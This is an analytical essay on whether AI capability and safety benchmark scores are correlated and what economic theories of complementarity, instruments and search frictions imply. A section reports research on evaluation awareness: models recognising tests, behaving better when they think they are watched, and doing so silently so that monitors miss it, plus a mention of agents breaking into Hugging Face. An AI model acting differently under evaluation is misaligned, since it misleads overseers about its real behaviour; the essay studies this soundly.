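Incompetence can also look like safety, which may explain some of the reversal. A model's honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of items on which it lies, and the test can't catch a model lying about an item on which it has no consistent belief. Suppose a weak model has beliefs about 40% of the items and lies about half of those. It lies on 20% of all items and scores 80%. A stronger model that has beliefs about 90% of the items and lies about a third of those scores only 70%, even though it is less likely to lie when it has a belief. Dividing the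 number of lies by the number of items on which the model has a belief would correct this, but each model would then be scored on a different set of items.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also compared what models believed with what they stated under pressure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.0% on honesty when it reasoned at length before answering and 74.2% when it didn't. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for this result, because the model presumably knew much the same in both conditions.

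Incompetence distorts tests of dangerous actions more severely. A model that can't carry out a cyberattack gets a perfect safety score on any test that counts only completed attacks, however willing it is to try. For example, if a weak model attempts an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, it completes attacks in 4% of runs. If a strong model attempts an attack in only 10% of runs but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, it completes attacks in 9% of runs. Across models like these, capability would correlate negatively with measured safety, even though the stronger models attempt fewer attacks.

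Evaluators can reduce the effect of ability on safety scores by counting attempts instead of successes, or by choosing harmful tasks that every model can do. Neither method removes the effect entirely. A weak model may make no attempt because it fails to identify the opportunity, and tasks easy enough for every model may not show how the strongest models would behave on harder ones.

### Tests that models recognise

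A test that measures only behaviour can still favour capable models if they recognise it as a test and behave better because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic saw this rate rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

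*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers weakened internal features that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which moved its results towards those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so it belongs to the generation that Jan Leike described as considerably better behaved than Anthropic's models from May. Some of that improvement may have come from recognising the audits, but it is hard to know how much, because the weakened features may also affect behaviour in other ways.

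Newer models are generally better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured performance as the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

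The effect of size is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal activations of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with size along a power law. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) instead asked 37 open models to classify transcripts. Ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07 to the score, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. These scores partly reflected the format of the prompts. When the researchers varied format independently of purpose, the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.62, and several models that had done well dropped to around chance.

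Awareness of being tested could create a sizeable correlation by itself. AISI asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that both models recognise tests at these rates, never misbehave in a test they recognise, and misbehave in 10% of all other cases, including real use. Their measured rates of misbehaviour would be 8.75% and 5.45%, so the newer model's rate would be 38% lower even though the two behave equally well in real use.

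The assumption that recognition always prevents misbehaviour is extreme, and the evidence for weaker versions is mixed. The LessWrong post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and AISI, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates measured safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which a model's saying that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour.

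Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it thought a request was meant to test its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the request was meant to test its boundaries.

Nayan and colleagues also found evidence against the simple claim that models behave well only when watched. They gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models behaved well only in tests, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. However, models may not treat such statements in a prompt as true.

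Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the runs in which they mention one can miss others in which they recognised it. Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at identifying tests when asked, but it mentioned them unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that, in six open models, an internal signal of being tested had a correlation below 0.19 with what the models wrote about being tested.

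Donnelly and colleagues checked whether researchers could detect silent awareness by reading a model's activations. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then used the sign as a label for each prompt and compared it with the predictions of three families of detection methods, none of which recovered the label reliably.

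Their model also recognised some kinds of test far more readily than others. When told in its prompt that it belonged to the family of models that use the sign, it marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU's exam questions, 14.8% of its answers to real users, and only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. These rates may partly reflect how the researchers trained it, but they are a reason not to correct every benchmark by one overall rate of awareness.

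Another remedy is to make tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute built a tool that simulates deployment settings. When the institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, a preview version of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but both could still tell tests from real use when asked.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what the right result was because they had created the difference. With an ordinary model, nobody knows this in advance, and outsiders can't adjust the activations of most commercial models.

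### Measurement noise

Random error pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If the errors in the two scores are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of capability score × reliability of safety score)

Capability scores that combine many benchmarks are usually reliable, but tests of rare misbehaviour may not be. Suppose models misbehave in about 5% of runs on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 100 runs per model, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2.18 points, so the reliability is 2²/(2² + 2.18²), or 0.46. Even if the capability score is perfectly reliable, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.41 with 100 runs per model and 0.57 with 1,000.

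Noise could therefore make a safety test look more distinct from capability than it is. If a test is noisy enough, its correlation with capability will fall below 0.4, Ren and colleagues' threshold for a low correlation, whatever the test measures. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

Crude scoring adds more error. Nayan and colleagues first used keywords to decide whether models had complied with harmful requests, and found that 1 of 140 comparisons between introductions was statistically significant. The number rose to 21 when a language model judged the answers instead. Better questions also reduce error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that questions chosen for their statistical properties recovered full benchmark scores more accurately than the same number chosen at random.

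An analyst who knows both tests' reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The estimate is less precise than the observed correlation, and it will be wrong if the tests' errors aren't independent, for instance because one lenient judge scored both. The correction also doesn't remove overlap. If random error reduced the reliability of the 0.7 and 0.3 score to 0.9, its correlation with capability would fall from 0.92 to 0.87. The correction would restore it to 0.92, even though true safety in that example is unrelated to capability.

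## When does a positive correlation reveal complementarity?

Suppose better tests remove the distortions from overlap, test awareness and noise, and more capable models still turn out to be safer. Under one economic theory, this correlation would be evidence of complementarity. A firm that gains more from one practice when it already uses another will tend to adopt both, so complements should often appear together.

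Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, trace the formal theory of complementarity to Milgrom and Roberts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994), in *The Firm as an Incentive System*, argued that strong performance incentives, workers' ownership of assets and freedom from direct controls are complementary ways of motivating workers, and should therefore vary together across firms. For example, a salesperson on commission has more reason to use a free schedule well than one on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom related their argument to evidence on how companies organise, pay and manage sales forces.

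In *Complementarity and External Linkages* (1990), Arora and Gambardella used correlation to test for complementarity. They studied large American, European and Japanese chemical and pharmaceutical companies that worked on biotechnology through several kinds of link with universities and small research firms. They showed that if any two kinds of link are complements, companies' use of them is positively correlated. The correlations in their data were positive, even after they controlled for company characteristics. But they proved only that complementarity implies correlation. Inferring complementarity from correlated capability and safety scores also requires ruling out other sources of the correlation.

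### From a developer's choice to a correlation

Suppose a developer chooses capability c and safety s to maximise

ac + bs − c²/2 − s²/2 + kcs

Here a is the developer's return to the first unit of capability, after costs, and b is the same for safety. The squared terms make each further unit less worthwhile. Each unit of one property raises the return to the other by k, so k is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. It has to lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise the formula has no maximum.

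A small increase in capability adds a − c + ks to the payoff per unit. At the best choice this is zero, so c = a + ks. By the same reasoning, s = b + kc. Solving the two equations together gives

c = (a + kb) / (1 − k²)

s = (b + ka) / (1 − k²)

For example, if a and b are both 1 and k is 0.5, the developer chooses 2 units each of capability and safety. If a new alignment method then raises b to 1.75, safety rises to 3 and capability rises to 2.5, even though the return to capability, a, hasn't changed. Capability would stay the same if k were 0, and would fall from 0.67 to 0.17 if k were −0.5.

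A correlation needs developers who differ. If a and b vary equally across developers and have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation between the chosen levels of capability and safety is

(2k + (1 + k²)r) / (1 + k² + 2kr)

When r is 0, the correlation reduces to 2k/(1 + k²), which always has the same sign as k, so a positive correlation implies complementarity. For example, the correlation is 0.38 when k is 0.2 and −0.38 when k is −0.2.

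Even then, k describes the developer's payoff, which combines what buyers will pay with what training costs. Suppose buyers' preference for having both properties together adds 0.5cs to a model's value, but capability makes safety harder to engineer, which adds 0.3cs to the model's cost. Then k is 0.2, and the correlation is positive even though capability and safety are substitutes in production. So even if every assumption behind the formula holds, a positive correlation does not show that capability research will make safety cheaper.

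### Correlated returns

The inference can fail when r isn't 0. If k is −0.2 and r is 0.6, capability and safety are substitutes, but their correlation across developers is +0.28. This could happen if some developers have much more money than others and can more easily afford both. If k is 0.2 and r is −0.6, the properties are complements, but their correlation is −0.28. This could happen if some developers sold mainly to customers who want the most powerful model, and others to hospitals and banks that want the most dependable one.

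The correlation between the choices is greater than r when k is positive and less than r when k is negative. So a positive correlation reveals complementarity only if it is greater than r, the correlation that the developers' returns would produce alone. Here is what an observed correlation of 0.6 implies for different values of r.

| Correlation between returns, r | Implied k | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
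| 0 | 0.33 | Complements |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | Complements |
| 0.6 | 0 | No interaction |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | Substitutes |
| 0.9 | −0.37 | Substitutes |

An analyst can't tell from the models' scores which row applies. Which row applies depends on what makes capability and safety worthwhile for each developer, and on how much of this the analyst can observe.

*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) analyses this problem for firms whose returns vary in ways researchers can't observe. It finds that the direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns are correlated. It also shows that, under some conditions, several methods have similar biases. An analyst therefore can't treat agreement between two methods as confirmation unless there is some reason to think they would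 fail in different ways.

### Whether developers choose well

The formula also assumes that every developer finds its best combination of capability and safety. If developers chose the two at random, the correlation would be zero whatever the value of k. Klein quotes Athey and Stern on how much social scientists disagree about this assumption. Economists usually assume that firms do as well as they can within their constraints. Organisational ecologists think that firms change slowly and that selection eliminates the poorly adapted ones. According to the "garbage can" theory of organisations, people may be systematically misinformed about the costs and benefits of their own organisation's practices.

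AI developers have some of the problems that the garbage can theory describes. They can decide how much to spend on safety training, but they learn how safe the model is only afterwards, sometimes after an accident. OpenAI presumably didn't intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. If such surprises are random, they weaken the correlation that complementarity would otherwise produce. But surprises can also create a correlation by themselves. For example, a rushed schedule could leave a model both less capable and less safe than its developer intended.

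*Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) used simulations to examine how well developers have to choose before the correlation becomes informative. Each simulated firm tried between 2 and 64 random combinations of two practices and kept the most profitable. Firms that tried more combinations usually ended up closer to the best one. The paper then measured how often different statistical tests detected complementarity in samples of 300 firms, and how often they reported it when there was none.

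One of these tests, the adoption test (Masschelein and Moers call it the demand specification), measures whether firms that use more of one practice also use more of the other, after controlling for the firms' circumstances. In the simulation, it kept false positives at the intended rate and could still detect a real complementarity when firms had made few tries. Masschelein and Moers, citing Brynjolfsson and Milgrom's *Complementarity in Organizations*, note that choices in a real sample are neither fully optimal nor fully random. The simulation suggests that this alone need not make the adoption test unreliable.

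That is encouraging for applying the test to AI developers, who are still experimenting with how to combine capability and safety. However, the simulated firms were modelled on accounting studies, in which the typical correlation between a practice and a feature of the firm's environment was only 0.16. The main difficulty in AI is that some features of a developer's environment correlate much more strongly with capability.

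### Compute, dates, money and staff

Many of the things that make capability more worthwhile for a developer do the same for safety, so r is probably well above zero. Developers need computing power for larger training runs, and also for safety training and automated audits. A developer that releases a model later can draw on more published research about both properties. A company with more money can hire more people to work on both. Skilled engineers can clean up training data, which may remove both factual errors and examples of deception. How people find colleagues and which models companies release may also contribute to the correlation.

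Release date alone could account for a large correlation. If capability and safety each correlate with date at 0.8, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The correlation among models of the same age, which statisticians call a partial correlation, would then be

(observed correlation − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64)

If the observed correlation is 0.7, the correlation among models released at the same time is only 0.17. If the observed correlation is 0.5, it is −0.39, so the more capable of these models would tend to be less safe. If release date gives the developers' returns a correlation r of 0.64, the correlation between their choices stays positive unless k is below about −0.36.

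When *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the *Safetywashing* results on the forum LessWrong, a reader, shash42, raised a similar objection. More capable models came out later and had probably received more safety work, which could explain why the two scores rose together. On this view, the correlation mostly reflects how AI has developed so far. Shash42 added that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their models, tests of that knowledge would start to correlate positively with capability. Anyone could also make a safety benchmark look less related to capability by including more models with special safety treatment.

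adamk, a co-author of the study, agreed that the correlations shouldn't be taken to show a causal connection between general capability and a particular kind of safety. They depend on which capability benchmarks and models the researchers choose, adamk wrote, and may not persist in more capable models or ones built with new safety techniques. adamk defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models grow.

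Even if capability doesn't cause safety, a correlation between them can help predict whether later models will be safer, as long as whatever produced the correlation continues. If developers keep putting more safety work into each generation, later models may well be safer. But if regulators see the correlation, conclude that capability brings safety, and stop requiring that work, they remove the cause of the correlation, and the next generation may be more capable without being safer.

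adamk also suggested calculating correlations only among models that developers built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. The comparison between base models and chat models goes some way towards this, because developers do much of their safety work while turning a base model into a chat model. Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench still correlated with capability at 0.64 among base models, compared with 0.79 among chat models. Increasing investment in chat training can't explain the correlation among base models. This counts against shash42's explanation for MT-Bench, but MT-Bench mainly rewards good answers, so the result says little about benchmarks of deception or unauthorised actions. Across the alignment, truthfulness and toxicity tests, adamk reported, the differences between base and chat models were smaller and less consistent than the researchers had expected.

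### Controlling for computing power

Comparing only models that took the same amount of computing power to train is of limited help, because such models are nearly equal in capability. Among base models, adamk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between training compute and the capability score. Compute therefore predicts about 92% of the variance in capability (0.96 squared), which leaves only about 8%. An analyst would need about 13 times as many models to estimate the relationship between capability and safety as precisely as if capability and compute were unrelated.

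Much of the remaining 8% of the variance in the capability score could also be random error. If random error made up 5% of the total variance, it would make up almost two thirds of what was left after controlling for compute. The correlation between capability and safety after controlling for compute would then look weak even if the true relationship was strong.

A rough calculation with MT-Bench shows how unstable the result would be. Among chat models, MT-Bench has a correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with compute. If compute and capability correlate at 0.96 in this group too, the partial correlation between MT-Bench and capability, controlling for compute, is 0.13. It would be 0.38 if MT-Bench's correlation with compute were 0.75, and −0.18 if it were 0.85. With only 21 chat models in the compute comparison, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.05.

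Controlling for compute also changes the question. Developers usually make models more capable by using more compute, so comparing models with equal compute would remove most of the variation in capability that an analyst wanted to study. The remaining differences come from better data, algorithms and staff. A company with better engineers may get more capability out of the same compute and also be better at safety training, so staff could still affect the correlation.

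An analyst can already run an adoption test on public data, using benchmark scores, release dates and estimates of training compute. The test can't adjust for developers' safety budgets or the number of people who work on each property, because these figures are mostly unpublished. A negative result would be more informative than a positive one. Money and talent should raise both scores, so a clearly negative correlation after adjusting for release date and compute would be hard to attribute to them.

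### The performance test

Another approach is to look at how well different combinations turn out. The analyst estimates

outcome = constant + α × capability + β × safety + κ × capability × safety

The coefficient κ (kappa) on the product is the extra gain from having both properties, beyond the sum of their separate gains. In the two-by-two table of complements, safety added 2 to the payoff from a weak model and 10 to the payoff from a capable one, so κ is 10 − 2 = 8.

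This test requires some developers to have made bad choices. If nearly every developer of a capable model also makes it safe, there are very few capable but unsafe models to compare. Masschelein and Moers point out that when all firms choose optimally, researchers can't detect the effects of practices on performance, however large they are.

With the developers' payoff function from earlier, the problem is even worse. Substituting the best choices of c and s back into it shows that a developer who chooses perfectly will earn

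c²/2 + s²/2 − kcs

Suppose an analyst can't observe a and b and regresses the payoff on c, s, their squares and their product. The coefficient on the product will be −k, which makes complements look like substitutes. The sign is wrong because a developer that chooses high capability and low safety must have an unusually high return to capability, and the analyst mistakes the resulting high payoff for a benefit of the unbalanced combination. If developers chose c and s at random, the regression would estimate k correctly.

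| How developers choose | Correlation of capability and safety, if r = 0 | Coefficient on their product |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 2k/(1 + k²) | −k |
| At random | 0 | k |

In Masschelein and Moers' simulations, the performance test produced too many false positives however close firms' choices were to optimal, and it increasingly missed real complementarity as those choices improved. They recommend the adoption test for most observational samples. Omitted common causes can distort the results of both tests, but the adoption test was more robust to them in the simulations.

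The performance test also needs to control for interactions with release date. Suppose safety becomes more valuable to developers over time, because customers are giving AI systems more responsibility, and capability also rises. Later models will then combine high capability with a high return to safety, and κ will be positive even if capability does nothing to make safety more valuable. To account for this, the analyst must include date multiplied by safety and date multiplied by capability, as well as date itself. Masschelein and Moers found that most accounting studies of this kind omit such interaction terms.

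*Three-Way Complementarities* combined both approaches in a study of 189 firms. Firms were most likely to adopt software for managing staff if they had also adopted performance pay and methods for analysing staff data. The software was associated with a large productivity premium in firms that had all three, and with less benefit in firms that adopted it alone. The benefit of having all three was disproportionately larger than the benefit of any pair. This could matter for AI if capability raises the value of safety only when a developer gives its models a third thing, such as access to customers' files. An analysis of capability and safety alone would then average over developers for whom the two are complements and developers for whom they hardly interact.

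For AI models, the main obstacle is finding a suitable outcome. Developers publish prices, and some platforms report how much people use each model, so a researcher could test whether safety increases use more for more capable models. This would be evidence about complementarity in the product's value. Testing whether capability also makes safety cheaper to produce would require data on how much developers spent to reach a given level of safety, which companies rarely publish. Profits from individual models are also mostly private.

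### Changing the cost of one property

Athey and Stern's solution is to find an instrument, which is a factor that affects the return to one practice and is unrelated to the unobserved returns to either. If an event raises b and leaves a unchanged, the resulting change in capability divided by the change in safety is exactly k. In the earlier example, where k was 0.5, the new alignment method raised safety by 1 and capability by 0.5. This method works even if money and talent make a and b highly correlated, because the analyst uses only the changes that the event caused.

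Hong, Kueng and Yang applied this idea to Canadian firms in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*. They used regional differences in the progressivity of income tax as an instrument for performance pay. A more progressive tax takes a larger share of the bonus from an exceptionally good year, so it should make performance pay less attractive, but it has no obvious direct effect on whether managers delegate decisions. If firms in regions with more progressive taxes also delegate less, delegation and performance pay are probably complements. The inference would fail if these regions also differed in some other way that affected delegation, such as their mix of industries.

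A shortage of advanced chips raises the cost of capability in AI, but it doesn't offer a similar opportunity, because safety training and testing also use chips, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. A change in the price of compute therefore affects both properties. Suppose cheaper chips raise b by half as much as a, and k is −0.2. Safety will then rise by a third as much as capability, and an analyst who thinks chips affect only capability will estimate k at 0.33. If cheaper chips raise a and b equally, capability and safety will rise by the same amount whatever k is, and the analyst will estimate k at 1, the strongest possible complementarity.

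A law that forces developers to make their models safer would allow the reverse test. Each developer's best level of capability would become c = a + ks, so capability should rise after the law takes effect if capability and safety are complements, and fall if they are substitutes. The best test would compare developers the law covers with similar ones it doesn't, over the same period.

Real mandates are unlikely to be so simple. A law that requires reports and audits may take up the time of engineers who would otherwise improve capability, which would make the properties look more like substitutes than they are. If the law applies only to models above a certain size, it also gives developers a reason to limit capability to stay below the threshold, even if safety itself does not reduce the return to capability. And a law that only requires companies to document existing practice may not make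 models safer, which would leave no change in safety to compare with the change in capability.

Such studies are possible when there are enough firms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, Wang and Wu (2025) followed 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020 to find out whether AI complements the lean startup method, in which a company develops products through prototypes and experiments with customers. They used local government policies that encouraged AI as the outside influence on whether firms adopted it. They concluded that the two are complements and that either one alone brings limited benefit.

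The result depended on the kind of AI and the kind of experimentation. Prototyping complemented AI that searches for new opportunities only when startups were developing a product for the first time, and controlled experiments complemented AI that improves existing processes only when startups were updating a product. Capability and safety are at least as varied. General knowledge might make honesty easier to train, while skill at hacking might make it harder to keep an agent within its authorised limits. A single k for all capability and all safety would hide this difference.

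AI researchers know roughly when chip shortages and new laws occurred and can measure models from before and after. But only a few dozen companies train large general-purpose models, and they often respond to the same events in the same year. With so few companies, one company's unrelated change of strategy could determine the result. Researchers can also alter a model's capability or safety directly in experiments, which avoids waiting for an event that affects only one of the two.

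### Following developers over time

Comparing a developer's models with its own earlier ones removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as the founders' attitude to risk. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (Wang, 2023) applies this approach to consumer purchases. People who buy one organic product often buy others, perhaps because they like organic food in general, even if no product makes another more useful. Wang's method compares the same people's purchases before and after a change in something that affects only one product, such as its price. If a higher price for one product also reduces demand for another, the two are complements.

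The method allows each person to have lasting preferences that researchers don't observe, but it assumes that the distribution of other, temporary influences doesn't change over time. That assumption is often plausible for shoppers over a few weeks, but much less so for AI developers over several years, because safety techniques have improved and spread throughout the industry. A developer's later models may be both more capable and safer simply because the developer has learned from others.

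Researchers can remove changes that affect all developers equally by comparing each developer's gains with the average gains of the others. Suppose a developer raises its capability score by 10 points and its safety score by 4, while the others average gains of 6 and 3 over the same period. Its additional gains are 4 and 1, or 0.25 points of safety per point of capability, compared with 0.4 before the adjustment. Even 0.25 may overstate complementarity, since a developer that improves faster than its rivals has often raised more money and expanded its capability and safety teams together.

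The comparisons of successive models in HearsayBench remove lasting differences between companies, but there are only four pairs, and nobody knows how much safety work went into each model. A proper panel would need several models from each developer, all scored on the same tests. Researchers can run new tests on old models with open weights, but companies often withdraw older proprietary models, so researchers may be unable to run newer, better safety tests on them.

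Models of different sizes that one developer releases together offer a more practical comparison. They share a release date, a staff and often much of their training method, so comparing them holds several common causes fixed. If the developer also used the same safety training for each, the difference in their safety indicates fairly directly whether capability makes the same amount of safety work more effective. That is a question about production, which we can't answer from developers' choices alone. The comparison is less informative if the developer trained the small model to imitate the large one, which can pass on good and bad behaviour regardless of size, or gave the large model extra safety training because it expected more people to use that model.

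## Can search frictions pair strong with strong without complementarity?

The models in the last section treated each developer as a single decision-maker. But capability and safety both depend on people, who choose where to work while employers choose whom to hire. If the best capability researchers and the best safety researchers end up at the same companies, those companies' AI models will tend to score well on both. When strong partners tend to pair with each other, economists call it positive sorting, and they traditionally took it as a sign of complementarity.

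The argument comes from Becker's *A Theory of Marriage* (1973), which tried to explain who marries whom. *Search and Matching Models in Microeconomics* (Chade, Eeckhout and Smith, 2015) sets out the reasoning for a market without search frictions, where everyone can see all possible partners and each pair can divide its output however it likes. In such a market, strong people pair with strong people if production is supermodular, and with weak people if it is submodular.

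Suppose two strong people and two weak people have to work in pairs. A weak pair produces 2 and a mixed pair produces 3. Whether strength in one partner complements strength in the other depends on what a strong pair produces.

| | Output of a strong pair | One strong pair and one weak pair | Two mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| No interaction | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Substitutes | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

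Competition leads to whichever pairing produces more. Under complements, a strong person gains 2 units by having a strong partner instead of a weak one (5 − 3), while a weak person gains only 1 (3 − 2), so the strong person can outbid the weak one for a strong partner. Under substitutes, the strong person gains only 0.5, and the weak person wins the bidding. With no interaction, both gain 1, and Shimer and Smith (1997) point out in *Assortative Matching and Search* that every way of pairing people is then equally efficient. Consistent positive sorting in this market would therefore be good evidence of complementarity.

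In the 1974 version of *A Theory of Marriage*, Becker noted that spouses tend to resemble each other in IQ, education and height, and said his theory predicts the opposite mainly for earning power. Later studies found that better chief executives run better corporations and that more productive employees work for better firms. *Frictions Lead to Sorting* (Bartolucci and Monzón, 2014) lists these findings and argues that search frictions, the time and cost of finding a partner, could produce the same pattern without complementarity.

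### Why everyone prefers a strong partner

In the row with no interaction, a strong person contributes 2 to any pair and a weak person contributes 1. Without frictions, competition makes each person's earnings equal their contribution. A weak person who teams up with a strong one still earns 1, so nobody cares who their partner is.

Frictions change how partners divide their output. Suppose finding another partner takes so long that walking away is worth almost nothing. Neither partner can credibly threaten to leave, so they bargain to an even split. A strong person then earns 2 with a strong partner and 1.5 with a weak one, while a weak person earns 1.5 and 1. Everyone now prefers a strong partner, even though replacing a weak person with a strong one adds the same amount to a pair's output whoever the other partner is.

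That preference produces sorting only if people can replace their partners. When two strong people with weak partners meet, they leave those partners for each other. A weak person with a weak partner also wants to switch to a strong one, but only strong people without a partner will accept. Strong people therefore have more opportunities to move up, and over time more of them end up together.

### A market with two types

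Bartolucci and Monzón's simplest model has equal numbers of strong and weak people. In their example, people meet others at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, outside events end partnerships at a rate of 0.05, and the discount rate is 0.1. At these values, everyone prefers a strong partner when output is additive. The figures below are calculated from the paper's equations for how many people end up in each kind of pair. Bartolucci and Monzón do not report these figures themselves.

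Let s be the share of the whole population who are strong and have strong partners. The other strong people make up 0.5 − s, and any two of them who meet will pair up. Strong pairs break up only because of outside events. In a steady state, as many strong pairs form as end, so

0.1 × (0.5 − s)² = 0.05 × s

and s is 0.191.

Now let u be the share who are strong and have no partner. They will pair with anyone who is willing, which includes all the other unmatched people and everyone with a weak partner except weak people whose partner would be no worse than the newcomer. Since the newcomer is strong, nobody with a weak partner refuses. The people who accept add up to 0.5 + u, which gives

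0.05 × (0.5 − u) = 0.1 × u × (0.5 + u)

and u is 0.207. The remaining strong people, 0.102 of the population, have weak partners.

Finally, let w be the share who are weak and have weak partners. Weak pairs form when two unmatched weak people meet. They end because of outside events or because either partner meets an unmatched strong person, so

0.1 × (0.398 − w)² = w × (0.05 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.207)

and w is 0.098.

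| Share of the population | With a strong partner | With a weak partner | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.191 | 0.102 | 0.207 |
| Weak | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.300 |

Among people with partners, 65% of the strong have a strong partner, compared with 51% of the weak. The correlation between partners' types is a modest 0.14, even though strength in one partner does not raise the value of strength in the other.

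The payoffs explain why. A mixed pair produces 3, of which the strong partner contributes 2, but each partner takes about 1.50. Relative to having no partner, a strong person's discounted gain is 9.6 from a strong partner and 6.8 from a weak one. A weak person's gains are 6.8 and 4.5. Strong people also meet willing strong partners about 1.5 times as often as weak people do.

None of the three equations includes how much a pair produces, so the correlation is the same for complements and substitutes as long as everyone prefers a strong partner.

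| Output of a strong pair | Relationship | Correlation between partners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Complements | 0.14 |
| 4 | No interaction | 0.14 |
| 3.5 | Substitutes | 0.14 |

In the last row, sorting is positive even though mixed pairs would produce more. An economist who observed only who worked with whom could not tell the three rows apart.

This pattern breaks down if strong people are close enough substitutes for each other. If a strong pair produces less than about 3.43, a strong person gains so little from a strong partner that a weak partner can persuade them to stay by accepting a smaller share. Bartolucci and Monzón show this in a case where a strong pair produces 4 and a mixed pair 3.6. The weak partner takes less than half of the gains but ends up better off because the partnership lasts longer.

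Sorting is stronger when partnerships last longer. If outside events end them at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.39, because strong people have more time to find each other before they have to start again. As these events become extremely rare, sorting in the model approaches perfect.

Counteroffers weaken this positive sorting. In the basic model, someone who finds a new partner leaves the old one before negotiating, so the old partner can't bid to keep them. Bartolucci and Monzón also consider a version with bidding, in which people care only about their immediate payoff. When two strong people with weak partners meet, they stay with those partners and use the meeting to get better terms. Both would still leave for an unmatched strong person, so some positive sorting remains. Solving the equations for this version at the same rates gives a correlation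 of 0.07.

Bartolucci and Monzón also prove that with any finite number of types, not just two, everyone prefers stronger partners if meetings are rare enough relative to people's impatience and how often partnerships end. In a simulation with 100 types and additive output, stronger people had stronger partners throughout. When they doubled the meeting rate, the preference for stronger partners no longer held in bargaining between people of very different strengths, although that doesn't rule out positive sorting.

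Mistaking this kind of sorting for complementarity could lead to bad policy. Subsidising people while they wait for the right match can make sense if two strong partners really are worth more together. But if output is additive, rearranging the pairs adds nothing, and the subsidy only pays people to be idle for longer. Positive sorting isn't necessarily wasteful, though. Bartolucci and Monzón find that a planner who controlled every match and wanted to maximise additive output would also choose it, because leaving a strong person idle loses more output than leaving a weak one idle.

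### When frictions make sorting harder

The argument depends heavily on people being able to search while they have a partner. Bartolucci and Monzón reran their 100-type simulation, varying how intensively people with partners searched. When people with partners couldn't search at all, sorting was negative, although everyone still preferred strong partners. When they searched a third as intensively as people without partners, sorting was positive among the strong but not among the weak. At two thirds of the intensity, it was positive throughout.

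Without replacement, who ends up together depends entirely on whom people accept when they are single. If everyone accepts everyone, pairing is random. Otherwise, in this model, the weak turn each other down because the gains from pairing don't justify giving up the chance to meet someone stronger. The strong accept weak partners, so sorting is negative.

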